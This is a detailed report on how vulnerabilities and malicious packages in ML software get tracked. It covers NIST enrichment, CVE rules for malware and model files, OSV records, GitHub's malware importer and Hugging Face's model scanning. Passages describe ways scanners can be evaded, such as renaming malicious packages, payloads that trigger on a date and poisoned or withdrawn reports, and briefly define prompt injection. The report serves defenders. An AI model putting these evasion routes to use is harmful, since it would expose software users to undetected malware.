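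NIST also no longer routinely scores vulnerabilities that the CNA has already scored, and it re-analyses a changed record only if it knows the change materially affects the enrichment.

### What this means for a machine-learning library

NIST still seems fairly likely to enrich flaws in a popular inference server such as vLLM. It enriched CVE-2026-41523 two months after the change. CISA had recorded no known exploitation the day before, so NIST presumably chose the flaw because the government uses vLLM or because vLLM counts as critical software. NIST has also enriched the vLLM flaw in NVD's *CVE-2026-56340*, whose higher number suggests that it also came after the change.

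A typical library is smaller than vLLM. One that cleans text before training, for example, runs with ordinary privileges and doesn't control access to anything, so it probably isn't critical software. Unless NIST knows that an agency uses the library, its flaws get a product name only after attackers exploit them or someone emails NIST.

*Two Months In* (Bos, 2026) measured what happened to all records between 15 April and 15 June. The company that published the article on its site sells enriched CVE data, so it has an interest in the result, but the counts are specific enough for others to check.

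| Records, 15 April to 15 June 2026 | Number | Share of all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published | 13,441 | 100% |
| Selected by NIST for enrichment | 8,342 | 62% |
| Given a CPE name | 6,755 | 50% |
| Given a severity score by NIST | 2,645 | 20% |
| Not scheduled | 5,099 | 38% |

If a library had ten new vulnerabilities in that period, at the average rate NIST would have selected about six and named the product in about five. A scanner that relied on NIST's names would have missed the other five. NIST will have added some of the missing names since, as it was still working through the records it had selected. I expect a small library to do worse than average, since two of the three criteria favour software that governments and large companies run.

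The severity scores matter less here, because users can have one even when NIST adds none. NVD lists GitHub's scores for two vLLM flaws from 2026, for example. However, Bos points out that a missing NIST score is awkward for cloud providers under FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, which requires them to use NIST's own score.

### NIST's reasons and its critics'

NIST argues that it should spend its limited time on the flaws that could cause the most widespread harm. It accepts that a low-priority flaw may have a significant impact on the systems it affects, but says such flaws generally pose less risk to the country as a whole. It also wants time to build automated tools for the work.

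Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck told The Hacker News that she welcomed NIST's clarity, but complained that many vulnerabilities now have "no clear path to enrichment" for organisations that depend on NIST. She thinks nobody can feasibly enrich records by hand any more, and wants many organisations to share the work and automate it. David Lindner of Contrast Security, another security company, was more positive. He expects the change to push defenders to focus on KEV and evidence of real attacks instead of trying to fix every minor bug.

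Much of this disagreement depends on whose risk one considers. A government agency can reasonably ignore a flaw in a library that few organisations use, but that flaw may be the most important one of the year for a company that built its main product on the library. Lindner's approach doesn't help that company much, because a flaw enters KEV only after its first victims have been attacked.

Sources also disagree about how well NIST was doing before. VulnCheck estimates that NIST enriched only about 14,000 of the vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers, or 32%. NIST's own figure for the year is nearly 42,000, and Bos's data agrees with it. Both figures can be right, since NIST counted everything it enriched during the year, including older records. If so, about two-thirds of the records it enriched that year were for vulnerabilities from earlier years.

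NIST emphasises the growth in submissions as a cause of the backlog, while Bos traces the backlog's start in 2024 to late contract renewals and staffing problems. He finds that the median wait for an analysis fell from more than ten days in January 2026 to under four in May, but warns that these figures make NIST look faster than it is because they exclude records still in the queue.

By his figures, NIST appears to be working at about the same pace as before. It analysed 6,759 of the new records in 62 days, or roughly 40,000 a year at that rate. The same projection for CNAs gives about 79,000 published records a year.

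### Does malware get a CVE ID?

The CVE Program's board debated in August 2018 whether malicious packages should get CVE IDs. One participant cited `d3.js`, a typosquatting npm package that had received CVE-2017-16044. Art Manion of CERT/CC replied that such packages seemed out of scope: "Not a technical vulnerability, I accidentally installed malware." He wanted the public to hear about them but doubted that this was CVE's job. He favored leaving existing IDs alone and either issuing no more for malware or deliberately deciding to include it. Seifried (2018), in *Re: assignments for malware*, added that npm's problems weren't new, because Perl's package registry, CPAN, had many of the same ones.

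Under the current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, CNAs must not treat "general purpose deliberately malicious code" as a vulnerability, which matches Manion's position on ordinary malware. If someone has modified a product to make it malicious, CNAs "may" treat that as a vulnerability. A typosquatting package should therefore get no CVE ID, while a compromised release gets one if a CNA decides to assign it.

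CNAs do assign CVE IDs to compromised releases. MITRE's *Embedded Malicious Code* (2006) defines a weakness type for such cases, CWE-506, and at least 555 CVE records now refer to it. One of them, CVE-2026-111862, is for Rank Math SEO PRO, a plugin for the website software WordPress. Attackers had tampered with some copies of version 3.0.123 that users downloaded between 15 and 16 October 2026. In August, MITRE itself assigned CVE-2026-77651 to a compromised release of `arrayref`, a package for the Rust language. LiteLLM's malicious March releases apparently got no CVE ID, though they fit the same rule. The rule makes assignment optional, so somebody has to ask for an ID and a CNA has to agree.

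Some CNAs go further than the rules seem to allow. In September, the security group for CPAN gave an ID to the Perl module Crypt::SelfCertificate. Its record lists malware from version 1.01 onwards, so one could argue that a harmless module had turned malicious. Two days later, the group assigned another to IO::Socket::SSL::SelfCertificate, whose only listed version, 1.00, contained malware, so it is hard to see that module as a product that someone later modified. The group did act quickly, publishing the first module's CVE record on 22 September, the same day its scan found the module.

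Speed aside, the CVE format doesn't suit malware very well. The Rank Math record lists version 3.0.123 as affected, but according to its description, only copies from an 11-hour window were malicious, so the version number alone doesn't show whether a copy is compromised. A scanner that reads only the version will alert people with clean copies. CISA's assessment also marks exploitation as "none". That field makes sense for an accidental flaw, which is harmless until someone exploits it, but a malicious release is already an attack. One record for Ninja Tables Pro, another WordPress plugin, has both CISA's "none" and a "known exploited" tag from VulnCheck.

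The CVE record for Rank Math appeared more than three days after the last malicious download, so it could only help site owners find an infection.

### Hosted services and AI models

Many people use AI only through a company's servers. When the company fixes a flaw there, customers have no update to install, and scanners on their machines can't detect the flaw. CVE rules allow IDs for such services and require the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" if all known affected products are hosted this way. They recommend an ID when a flaw could cause significant harm or when others need to act, for example by replacing stolen credentials. The rules do not require a company to tell anyone about a smaller flaw it has fixed.

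The rules also forbid CNAs from basing a decision solely on the type of technology, and name AI and machine learning as examples, so a CNA can't refuse a request just because it concerns a model. But the rules contain nothing specific to model files. They define a vulnerability as a weakness in a "product", and leave CNAs to judge whether a set of weights counts as a product and what its version number would be.

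According to CVE Board minutes, the programme set up an AI working group to clarify its position, and the group later drafted a playbook for organisations that release products with AI in them. The draft mainly covers the unsafe loading of model files, as with pickle, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The group stressed that most issues arise in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves.

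NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the same position more firmly, and there is a good practical case for it. In the vLLM example, the fix belonged in vLLM, and one upgrade protected users from every model that might exploit the flaw. Assigning a CVE ID to each malicious settings file would have been endless work. The CNA rules also support this position for pickle. If a component can be used safely, each product that uses it unsafely gets its own ID, so a library that loads untrusted pickle files would seem to need one.

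The argument works less well for a model with harmful behaviour trained into its weights. Upgrading vLLM wouldn't remove the behaviour, because it isn't in the framework. Users need to know which model files to delete. If someone tampered with a genuine model, the rule on modified products might allow a CVE ID. If the publisher was hostile from the start, the ban on malicious code appears to rule one out. On a hub where anyone can upload, a hostile publisher is just as likely as tampering.

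*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) uses a system of AI agents to sort CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those about the AI supply chain and those about adversarial attacks on AI. The need for AI agents to find the AI-related ones suggests that the CVE list has no dependable label for them.

### More reports, and AI that finds them

AI is also increasing the number of reports. Participants at the programme's July 2026 conference described sharply higher workloads and more effort to separate useful findings from noise, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). They found the pace hard to sustain, and automation had brought only limited relief. About half of them handled incoming reports themselves, but their accounts are impressions rather than measurements.

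In April, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose team oversees the CVE Program, named OpenAI and Anthropic among the AI companies that should play a bigger role in it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The programme has since started a pilot in which researchers at the leading AI developers act as CNAs. In its guidance, the programme asks them to give every qualifying public disclosure a CVE ID, whatever its severity, and suggests that they use language models to assess how urgent a flaw is and to propose fixes.

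It also suggests recording the conditions under which an attack works. That would have been useful for the vLLM flaw, which affects only servers in optimised mode. This condition is in the CVE record's description, where a scanner is unlikely to use it, so everyone with an old version gets the same alert.

As the number of records grows, NIST will leave more of them unenriched unless the new CNAs supply product names themselves. CNAs can do this, as VulnCheck did when it put a CPE name in its record for Ninja Tables Pro. Even with complete records, users may not keep up. In Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI 'vulnpocalypse'*, Cerkovnik advises security leaders to prepare their bosses for the idea that never patching some flaws is an option.

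### Funding and alternatives

In April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE board that its contract to run the programme would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last moment. The incident showed how much of the world's vulnerability tracking depended on one agency's budget. Some board members announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to take over the programme.

A year later, MITRE still ran CVE and CISA was still its only sponsor. The CVE Foundation's *Improving CVE* proposes practical changes, including a shared ticketing system to let people track disputed or delayed IDs. The programme's finances aren't easy to examine, even for insiders. According to CVE Board minutes, one member filed a freedom-of-information request about MITRE's work and payment, but the government denied it because it lacked detail.

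The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened an official alternative, the European Vulnerability Database, in May 2025, although EU law had called for one before the scare. The database gives each entry its own number and lists the CVE ID beside it. It draws heavily on CVE records, so it is more a second place to read them than an independent source.

GCVE, a scheme from Luxembourg's incident response centre CIRCL, gives each participating organisation its own number and lets it assign vulnerability IDs without asking a central body. The number 0 is reserved for existing CVE IDs, so Rank Math's CVE-2026-111862 is also GCVE-0-2026-111862, and tools can use both systems together. If CVE's funding stopped, GCVE's members could still number new flaws. However, tools have to collect records from many publishers, and two publishers may give the same flaw different IDs. A scanner also can't match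 a GCVE or CVE ID to an installed package unless somebody adds the package's name.

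## Open advisory databases and malicious-package feeds

Several public databases avoid the naming problem by listing packages under the names developers type to install them. They publish advisories in the OSV (Open Source Vulnerability) format, so one scanner can read them all. The format began as a way to describe accidental flaws, but since 2023 a large public collection of malware reports has used it too.

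### What a record contains

This is the core of OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), a record of the March attack on LiteLLM, as it stood two days afterwards:

```
{
  "schema_version": "1.7.5",
  "id": "MAL-2026-2144",
  "published": "2026-03-24T11:15:14Z",
  "modified": "2026-03-26T10:03:39Z",
  "aliases": ["PYSEC-2026-2"],
  "summary": "Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)",
  "affected": [{
    "package": {"ecosystem": "PyPI", "name": "litellm"},
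    "versions": ["1.82.7", "1.82.8"]
  }]
}
```

The specification, OSV's *Open Source Vulnerability format*, has these main fields:

| Field | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| `id` | The record's own identifier. The prefix shows which database it came from. |
| `aliases` | Identifiers of the same problem in other databases |
| `published`, `modified` | Dates of the record's publication and latest change |
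| `withdrawn` | The date on which the publisher retracted the record. A record still in force has no such field. |
| `ecosystem`, `name` | The registry, and the package's name on it |
| `versions` | A list of affected versions |
| `ranges` | Affected versions given as start and end points |
| `details`, `references`, `credits` | A description, links and the finders' names |
| `database_specific` | Anything else the publisher wants to add, such as web addresses that the malware contacts |

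If the publisher had retracted the LiteLLM record, it would have an extra line such as `"withdrawn": "2026-04-01T09:00:00Z"` (an invented date).

A list of versions works well for a compromised release, which usually affects only one or two. For a vulnerability, a range is more convenient. The LiteLLM database flaw in versions 1.81.16 through 1.83.6 could be written like this:

```
"ranges": [{
  "type": "ECOSYSTEM",
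  "events": [{"introduced": "1.81.16"}, {"fixed": "1.83.7"}]
}]
```

The `introduced` field gives the first bad version, and `fixed` gives the first good one. If a package was malicious from the start, its record can cover every version by setting `"introduced": "0"` and omitting `fixed`.

The `published` date can be misleading. The LiteLLM record gives 11:15 UTC on 24 March, but its import log shows that the first report entered the collection at 22:11 that night. The earlier time comes from a report by Package Analysis, an automated OpenSSF system that installs new packages and monitors what they do. If its timestamp is right, the system flagged version 1.82.8 23 minutes after the upload and 43 minutes before Callum McMahon emailed PyPI. But PyPI received no report before his email, so nobody seems to have passed the finding on to the registry, and the finding took nearly 47 hours to reach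 the public record.

### How a scanner finds a match

The scanner sends the ecosystem, name and version of each installed package, either to OSV.dev, a public service that Google runs, or to a local copy of the data. The matching works roughly like this:

```
For each record in the database:
    If it has a withdrawn date, skip it.
    For each entry under "affected":
        If the ecosystem or the name is different, skip the entry.
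        If the version is in "versions", report a hit.
        If the version is inside one of the "ranges", report a hit.
If no record gave a hit, report nothing.
```

LiteLLM 1.82.8 matches the record above, and 1.82.6 doesn't. For many registries, OSV expands version ranges into full lists to make exact matching easier.

If a record has neither a list nor a range of affected versions, no version can match it, so the scanner reports nothing and the package looks clean. A tool can avoid this by leaving the version out of its query, which makes OSV.dev return every record for the package name. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) does this for axios, a popular JavaScript package. Omitting the version makes sense for a typosquatting package with no legitimate versions, but for LiteLLM it would alarm everyone who has a safe version.

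A lookup also gives no sign of a small mistake in the version number. Douglas's next example command checks axios 1.4.1, but the compromised release was 1.14.1. Anyone who copied the command would, by the rule above, have seen no malware record. Information can also go missing when another service copies a record. The security tool DevGuard lists no affected components in its copy of PYSEC-2026-2, another OSV record of the March attack.

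The match depends on the package's name, not its contents. Douglas tested a small scanner with a harmless dummy package that he had named `reuests`, after a known typosquat of `requests`, and the scanner was meant to flag it. For the same reason, a scanner would miss the real malware if someone copied it into a package with a different name.

### How the databases fit together

| Database | Prefix | Contents |
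| --- | --- | --- |
| Python advisory database | PYSEC | Vulnerabilities and some compromised releases on PyPI |
| GitHub Advisory Database | GHSA | Vulnerabilities and malware in many ecosystems |
| OpenSSF malicious-packages | MAL | Malware in any ecosystem that the OSV format supports |
| OSV.dev | Keeps the source's prefix | Copies of the three above and many others |

GitHub imports the Python database's records, and OSV.dev imports GitHub's. Records can list the IDs used elsewhere for the same problem as aliases, which let a tool match the records and show a single alert. For example, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026), about a LiteLLM vulnerability fixed in version 1.84.0, lists a CVE ID and a GitHub ID as aliases. Chainguard's *CGA-2gpp-wwf2-657c* (2026) puts the same two IDs in a different field, `upstream`, because Chainguard distributes its own builds of open-source software and the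 record covers its own package. Chainguard's record is dated 17 June and the Python one 29 June, so the choice of database can change when a user is warned by 12 days.

The OpenSSF repository opened in October 2023 with over 15,000 reports from Package Analysis, GitHub and the security company Checkmarx. Brown and Kadouri explained in the launch announcement that registries often delete malicious packages without leaving a public record. Previously, anyone who wanted to know which packages had been deleted had to piece it together from scattered posts or buy a commercial feed.

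It has grown about fifteenfold since then. The search site Vulners listed 225,535 of its records in early June 2026. OSV's *MAL-2026-10953* (2026) is dated 20 July, and OSV's *Vulnerability Database* later listed MAL-2026-18748. If the identifiers run in sequence, contributors added about 7,800 records between those two, which would bring the total to at least 233,000.

The total is a poor measure of how well the repository covers Python, the main language of AI development. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, contributes the findings of its Inspector scanner. By 13 May, Inspector had identified 188,538 malicious packages on npm and 12 on PyPI. If the repository includes them all, AWS's npm findings make up more than four-fifths of it.

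Contributors can send a single report, a bulk import or an automatic stream. OpenSSF's *How to contribute* requires review of all submissions and says automatic streams should have a low rate of false positives. Each record covers one package. When several sources report the same package, the software combines their version lists and joins their descriptions end to end. It also discards severity scores, so a tool that hides low-severity alerts needs a separate rule for malware.

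The October attack on LiteLLM shows the weakness of this approach. Version 1.107.0 was added to the March record instead of getting a new identifier. This apparently happened on 29 October, eight days after the attack, and a scanner that relied only on this repository would have missed the release until then. The amended OSV record also contradicts itself. The main description names the malicious files and explains how they steal credentials, but the Amazon Inspector text below it claims that the release contains no credential theft or backdoor. A scanner still flags 1.107.0 because it is in the version list, but an engineer who opens the record to check the alert may conclude that it's a false alarm.

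### How GitHub imports malware reports

Until 2026, GitHub's malware advisories covered only npm, where GitHub's own staff and tools look for malicious packages. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that building similar detection for other registries would have taken years, so the company wrote one program to import OpenSSF's reports. GitHub's advisories now cover eight ecosystems: npm, PyPI, Maven, RubyGems, NuGet, Go, crates.io and PHP Composer. Dependabot, GitHub's alerting tool, can use them if a project's owner turns on malware alerts.

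The importer works as follows:

1. It collects the files that have changed in the OpenSSF repository since the last run.
2. It checks each record's required fields, types and format. It rejects and logs any invalid record without trying to repair it.
3. It drops records that began at GitHub. GitHub sends its npm findings to OpenSSF, so otherwise it would import its own data in a loop. An origin label, `ghsa-malware`, identifies them.
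4. It translates the rest into GitHub's own format, for example by changing "PyPI" to "pip" and converting lists of versions into ranges. It also saves the complete original.
5. It publishes the advisories without human review.

In GitHub's tests, step 3 removed more than half of each month's new npm reports. An npm package listed by both GitHub and OpenSSF may have been checked only once, so agreement between the two databases is not necessarily independent confirmation.

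GitHub also added protections against bad data from OpenSSF. If a run would create more than a set number of advisories, it publishes nothing and alerts staff. Each advisory links to the exact change in the OpenSSF repository that produced it, so staff can investigate a bad one quickly. They can also undo a whole batch at once.

The limit could delay alerts about real attacks, because some are very large. According to an OpenSSF record on Vulners, in May 2026 an attacker used one npm account to publish 631 malicious versions of 314 packages in 22 minutes. On npm, GitHub might have caught these itself. But if a similar attack hit PyPI and produced enough reports to exceed the limit, the importer would stop, and it would send no alerts until an engineer had looked at the batch. GitHub doesn't say what the limit is.

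### The reviewed route for vulnerabilities

GitHub handles ordinary vulnerabilities much more slowly. It copies records from the NVD automatically, but they remain "unreviewed" and don't trigger Dependabot alerts until GitHub staff have checked the package name, affected versions and severity.

*Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 288,604 advisories up to August 2025 and found that GitHub had reviewed only 8.2% of them. This figure understates GitHub's coverage of the packages it supports, because the advisories include NVD entries for all kinds of software, most of which isn't a package on a registry that GitHub supports.

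Reviewed advisories mostly arrive in one of two ways. A project's maintainers can write one on GitHub, or GitHub can take it from the NVD. For advisories published after June 2022, the times were:

| | Written by maintainers on GitHub | Taken from the NVD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publication to review, median | 11 hours | 20 hours |
| Reviewed within five days | 95.4% | 78.2% |
| Release of the fix to review, median | 2 days | 28 days |
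| Release of the fix to review, slowest 10% | Over 79 days | Over 673 days |

GitHub's reviewers typically need less than a day in both cases, so most of the extra time for NVD advisories seems to pass before GitHub publishes them. During that time, attackers can study the public fix, but Dependabot can't yet prompt users to install it.

Segal and colleagues also built a simple queueing model of the average time from fix to review:

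*T* = 1/(μ₁ − λ) + *p*/μ₂

Here λ is the number of advisories that arrive each day, μ₁ is the number GitHub can review each day, *p* is the share that goes through the NVD first, and 1/μ₂ is the average delay this adds. With their estimates:

*T* = 1/(3.433 − 3.413) + 0.474/0.006 = 50 + 79 = 129 days

The average is much higher than the medians because a few advisories wait for years. If only 10% of advisories went through the NVD first, the second term would fall from 79 to about 17 days and the total to 67. So maintainers could greatly reduce the delay by writing their own advisories.

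The first term is less convincing. In the model, GitHub can review barely more advisories than it receives, so a 0.6% rise in arrivals would make the queue grow without limit. Yet *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) counted 10,492 reviewed advisories from 2026 by 23 September, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the three previous years. The largest contributor was OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, with 629. GitHub must have expanded its capacity considerably, which the model doesn't allow for.

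### Speed, mistakes and poisoned reports

GitHub argues that malware reports don't need the same review as vulnerability reports. Determining which versions a vulnerability affects is difficult, but a malware report is "close to binary (this package is hostile)", and waiting days for a reviewer would help the attacker.

This argument works well for typosquats, where every version is malicious. It's weaker for compromised releases, because someone has to work out which versions of a legitimate package are malicious. Even so, the March attack on LiteLLM suggests that automatic publication is worth the risk. OpenSSF's first report came in at 22:11 on 24 March, and GitHub's reviewed advisory, which OSV.dev also carries, followed at 14:25 the next day. If the importer had covered PyPI then, GitHub could have published an advisory up to 16 hours sooner.

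Even databases that people edit described the LiteLLM attack imperfectly. According to the Python database's entry, which OSV reproduces, the malware runs when someone imports a LiteLLM module. But in version 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, so users who had installed that version but never imported LiteLLM might have wrongly thought they were safe.

A false report can come from an honest mistake or from an attacker who has taken over a trusted source. GitHub's format check would stop neither, since a false record can be correctly formatted. The batch limit would stop a flood of false reports, but a single false record about a widely used package would get through. GitHub could trace and remove it, but by then thousands of teams might have seen the alert.

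The harm from a false malware report depends on how security tools respond to it. If a tool only sends an alert, a team may lose a day replacing passwords that nobody stole. If it blocks installation, software builds could fail at every company that uses the package. An attacker could also report the fixed version of a vulnerable package as malware to keep people on the vulnerable version. A tool that blocks installs should therefore probably require stronger evidence than one that only sends alerts.

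When OpenSSF learns that a whole report is false, it moves the report to a folder for withdrawn records and adds the date. If only some versions are harmless, it removes those from the affected list and notes the mistake. OSV.dev keeps withdrawn records but leaves them out of its responses to scanners. The alert disappears at the next scan, but a team that has already removed the package may never learn that it was safe. Attackers could also try to get a true report withdrawn, which would stop scanners that use OSV.dev from flagging the package. The attackers in March tried something similar when they closed the LiteLLM issue on GitHub.

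*PyFEX* (2026), a study of a tool for analysing Python malware, found 112 packages in its data that were labelled "malicious" but whose Python code did nothing harmful. Of these, 53 only printed a message and seven told users to install the correctly named package. One suspected cause is that PyPI often deletes every version of a project when one is malicious, and collectors then label the harmless older versions as malware. Some of the 112 labels may still be correct, because 22 of the packages contained executable files that the Python code didn't use and the study didn't analyse. The label also depends on the collector's rules. OpenSSF includes "security researcher activity" in its scope, so a researcher's harmless test package can belong in its repository.

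### What the feeds miss

No one knows how much malware the feeds miss altogether, because studies can count only what someone has found. *A Time Series Analysis of Malware Uploads to Programming Language Ecosystems* (2025) notes this limit and adds that researchers hadn't yet validated the OSV database. Researchers can still compare one source with another.

Sources that list malicious packages have little overlap. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) found that 80% of known malicious packages appeared in only one source, and only 10% in more than three. Only three academic collections overlapped substantially. A company that subscribes to a single feed could therefore miss many packages that others have already identified.

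Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PackageIntel*, tried to fill these gaps by collecting reports from 21 blogs, databases and other sources. They used GPT-4 to extract the package names and versions, for about nine cents per report. The resulting list had 20,692 malicious packages on npm and PyPI. Snyk's database lacked 2,100 of them (about 10%) and OSV lacked 3,265 (about 16%). The comparison doesn't count packages that Snyk or OSV had and the researchers didn't, so it doesn't show that the new list was complete.

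Their system also found 76.6% of npm packages and 70.3% of PyPI packages before Snyk did. In one example from late 2022, a researcher at the security company Phylum tweeted about the malicious PyPI package `colorwed` on the day it was uploaded. JFrog, another security company, reported it on 24 November, and Phylum and Sonatype published reports on 15 December. Snyk's database didn't include it until 21 December, after people had downloaded it over 1,000 times.

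Guo and colleagues also found that 80.2% of their npm reports came from GitHub and 89% of their PyPI reports came from Phylum. If Phylum had stopped publishing, the public could have learned about far less PyPI malware.

Companies' own totals are hard to compare. ReversingLabs found just over 10,000 malicious packages in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). Sonatype counted 454,648 for the same year, according to Particle.news' *Sonatype Report Flags Industrialized Open‑Source Malware as Downloads Reach 9.8 Trillion* (2026). Better scanning alone can hardly explain a 45-fold difference, so the two companies are probably counting different things.

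Some collections cover more than packages. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026) reports more than 700 malicious "skills" (add-ons for AI agents) on OpenClaw's registry by the end of March. OpenSourceMalware tracks 16 ecosystems, twice as many as GitHub's import.

For vulnerabilities, most of the delay comes before anyone writes a record. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) measured a median of about 71 months between the first release of a vulnerable npm version and the flaw's publication in OSV or the NVD. The delay was similar at every severity level. Publishing every report instantly would barely shorten it, because defenders probably didn't know about the flaw for most of those six years.

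### What vendors keep for paying customers

Much of the basic information is free to read. Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting litellm package* (2026) publicly lists the malicious versions, and Snyk's customers also got direct alerts. Safety, another security company, made its advisory *SFTY-20260324-28516* (2026) public too, but it sells a firewall that blocks the package and a service that finds existing installations. Customers therefore pay mainly for speed and convenience.

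Companies have a reasonable case for charging. Scanning every new release costs money, and a company that gave everything away at once might have nothing left to sell. It would then scan less, and the public would lose too. Open data also helps competitors. Two days after its first record of the March attack, Safety added a second, *SFTY-20260324-33085* (2026), with text copied from the OpenSSF repository, including the note "Do not edit below this line". OpenSSF wants companies to reuse its reports, but a firm that pays for its own research may not want competitors to reuse it. Publishing exactly how a scanner works could also help attackers avoid it.

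That last point doesn't justify holding back the package's name and bad versions, which the attacker already knows. Withholding them leaves people without a subscription unprotected. Subscribing to one feed isn't enough either, because most malicious packages appear in only one source. The companies that spotted the October LiteLLM release within minutes, as TecnoAndroid reported, didn't necessarily keep the attack secret. By the next day, Help Net Security was quoting the security companies Socket, Wiz and Aikido on it. But a scanner that reads only OSV records can't use a news article, and the release wasn't in the OpenSSF record for another week.

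Amazon sells Inspector and still publishes its findings to the OpenSSF repository. This is easier for Amazon, which earns most of its money elsewhere, than for a start-up whose only product is a malware feed. Such a start-up could still publish each malicious package's name and affected versions immediately, and charge for blocking, support and detailed analysis.

Like some security companies, PyPI has a private database of reported malware. *SourceBroken* (2025), which studied how well a popularity score separates safe PyPI packages from malicious ones, took its labels partly from this database and partly from OpenSSF. PyPI may have good reasons to restrict access, since unconfirmed reports could harm innocent developers and the files are dangerous. But it could publish the names and versions of confirmed malware without either risk.

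## How model hubs scan, flag and remove harmful files

Hugging Face scans every file users upload and shows visitors the results, whereas PyPI leaves most scanning to outsiders. A bad result normally adds a warning label, but people can still download the file. In the main cases from 2026, the advice to people who already had a harmful model came from the researchers who found it.

### From upload to label

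A model on Hugging Face sits in a repository, a folder that keeps the history of its files. The hub starts a scan whenever someone saves a change there. It runs two scans of its own and displays results from three security companies:

| Scanner | What it looks for |
| --- | --- |
| ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program | Ordinary malware (it doesn't cover pickle attacks) |
| Hugging Face's pickle import scan | Suspicious functions that a pickle file would import |
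| Protect AI's Guardian | Harmful code in pickle, Keras and other model formats |
| JFrog's scanner | Code inside model files, which it then analyses for malicious use |
| VirusTotal | Matches in a large malware database |

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains the import scan. A pickle file must contain the names of the functions it will call, so the scanner can list them without loading the file. The hub shows this list beside the file and highlights suspicious names. JFrog says that Hugging Face built the scanner, Picklescan, with Microsoft. The scan's weakness is that many functions have both harmless and harmful uses. Hugging Face calls the scan "not 100% foolproof" and leaves users responsible for checking that a file is safe.

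Hugging Face's scanning partners partly make up for this. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, also draws on reports from bug hunters, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page. JFrog's scanner examines what the code inside model weights does because, as Hugging Face has observed, such code isn't always malicious. VirusTotal joined in October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025), and the hub links VirusTotal's results to a public report with the details.

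The published totals are large but hard to compare. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* gives a figure of 4 million models in its title. Carreira and Quintero's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* gives a figure of over 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories, according to a summary, and one repository can hold many files and versions.

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file gets an "ok" or an "infected" badge, usually within a few minutes. A file with neither badge is still waiting to be scanned, or its scan failed. A single unsafe file triggers a warning for the whole repository.

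When the scanners disagree, the hub shows the most severe result, as *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes. This helps when only one scanner spots an attack, but one scanner's mistake can also get a harmless model marked "Unsafe". In the study's tests, Protect AI and JFrog flagged harmless Keras models that contained a custom code layer, and JFrog's report described malicious code that wasn't there.

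The study also tested harmful models in a format that none of the scanners supported, and the hub labelled them "Safe" when "Not scanned" would have been accurate. A visitor might be careful with an unlabelled file, but "Safe" suggests that a scanner has examined the file and found nothing wrong.

### Why a label doesn't block the download

*Malware Scanning* describes a warning to visitors and advises the repository's owner to delete the suspicious file, but it doesn't describe a block like PyPI's quarantine. In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described a model that the hub had flagged as unsafe but anyone could still download. When Ali loaded it in an isolated environment, it opened a command shell, collected information about the machine and connected to outside servers.

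*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports 41 malicious models. When Ali and Case found them, Hugging Face's scanners had fully flagged six and partly flagged one. By September, 12 of the models that the scanners had missed were gone, but all seven flagged models were still online.

So a flag doesn't appear to lead to removal on its own. Most of the 41, though, have names that label them as security tests, and 35 had no downloads when Ali and Case found them. Hugging Face may tolerate labelled tests, and its own documentation links to a demonstration repository with a file called `danger.dat`. Owners may also have deleted some of the 12 themselves.

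False alarms are a stronger reason not to block every flagged file. Ali and Case ran four freely available scanners, including Picklescan, on 10,000 models. Together the scanners flagged 565, and a manual check confirmed that eight were malicious.

*Share of flags that were false* = 557 ÷ 565 ≈ 99%

Automatically blocking everything on that list would have cut off about 70 harmless models for each harmful one. Hugging Face uses a different set of scanners, so this ratio is not its own false-alarm rate. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* also warns, without giving a figure, that some models the hub marks as dangerous are harmless and some malicious ones are unmarked.

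A company can choose a stricter rule for its own staff, such as the automatic blocking that Protect AI offers to Guardian customers. A mistaken block there inconveniences only that company, which can make an exception, while a mistaken block on the hub would affect everyone who uses the model.

### What happens when researchers run the models

Ali and Case wanted fewer false alarms, so they built a tool, ModelShield, that loads each model and watches what it does. It works in four steps:

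1. It identifies the file format and makes up a suitable input, such as a random image for a vision model.
2. It puts a tag on the operation that loads or runs the model.
3. It records the requests that the tagged operation makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection. The tag carries over to any new process that the model starts, which separates the model's activity from the software around it.
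4. It compares the sequence with 195 known patterns. One pattern is to read a file of credentials, connect to an outside address and then send data.

On a standard test set of 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, ModelShield raised no false alarms but caught only 47 of the malicious ones. Picklescan caught 79 but raised 16 false alarms. The difference depends partly on what counts as malicious. Of the 37 models that ModelShield missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and most of those only printed a message. Another five needed packages that weren't installed, and ModelShield caught them once the packages were added.

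The tool's main weakness is that it detects only what happens during the test, so a harmful model that activates only on a certain date or input can pass. Ali and Case therefore recommend using it alongside ordinary scanners. The tool takes about 12 seconds to check a typical model, but slower ones raise the average to nearly 18, so one copy can check nearly 4,900 models a day. The tests left out files larger than 5 gigabytes.

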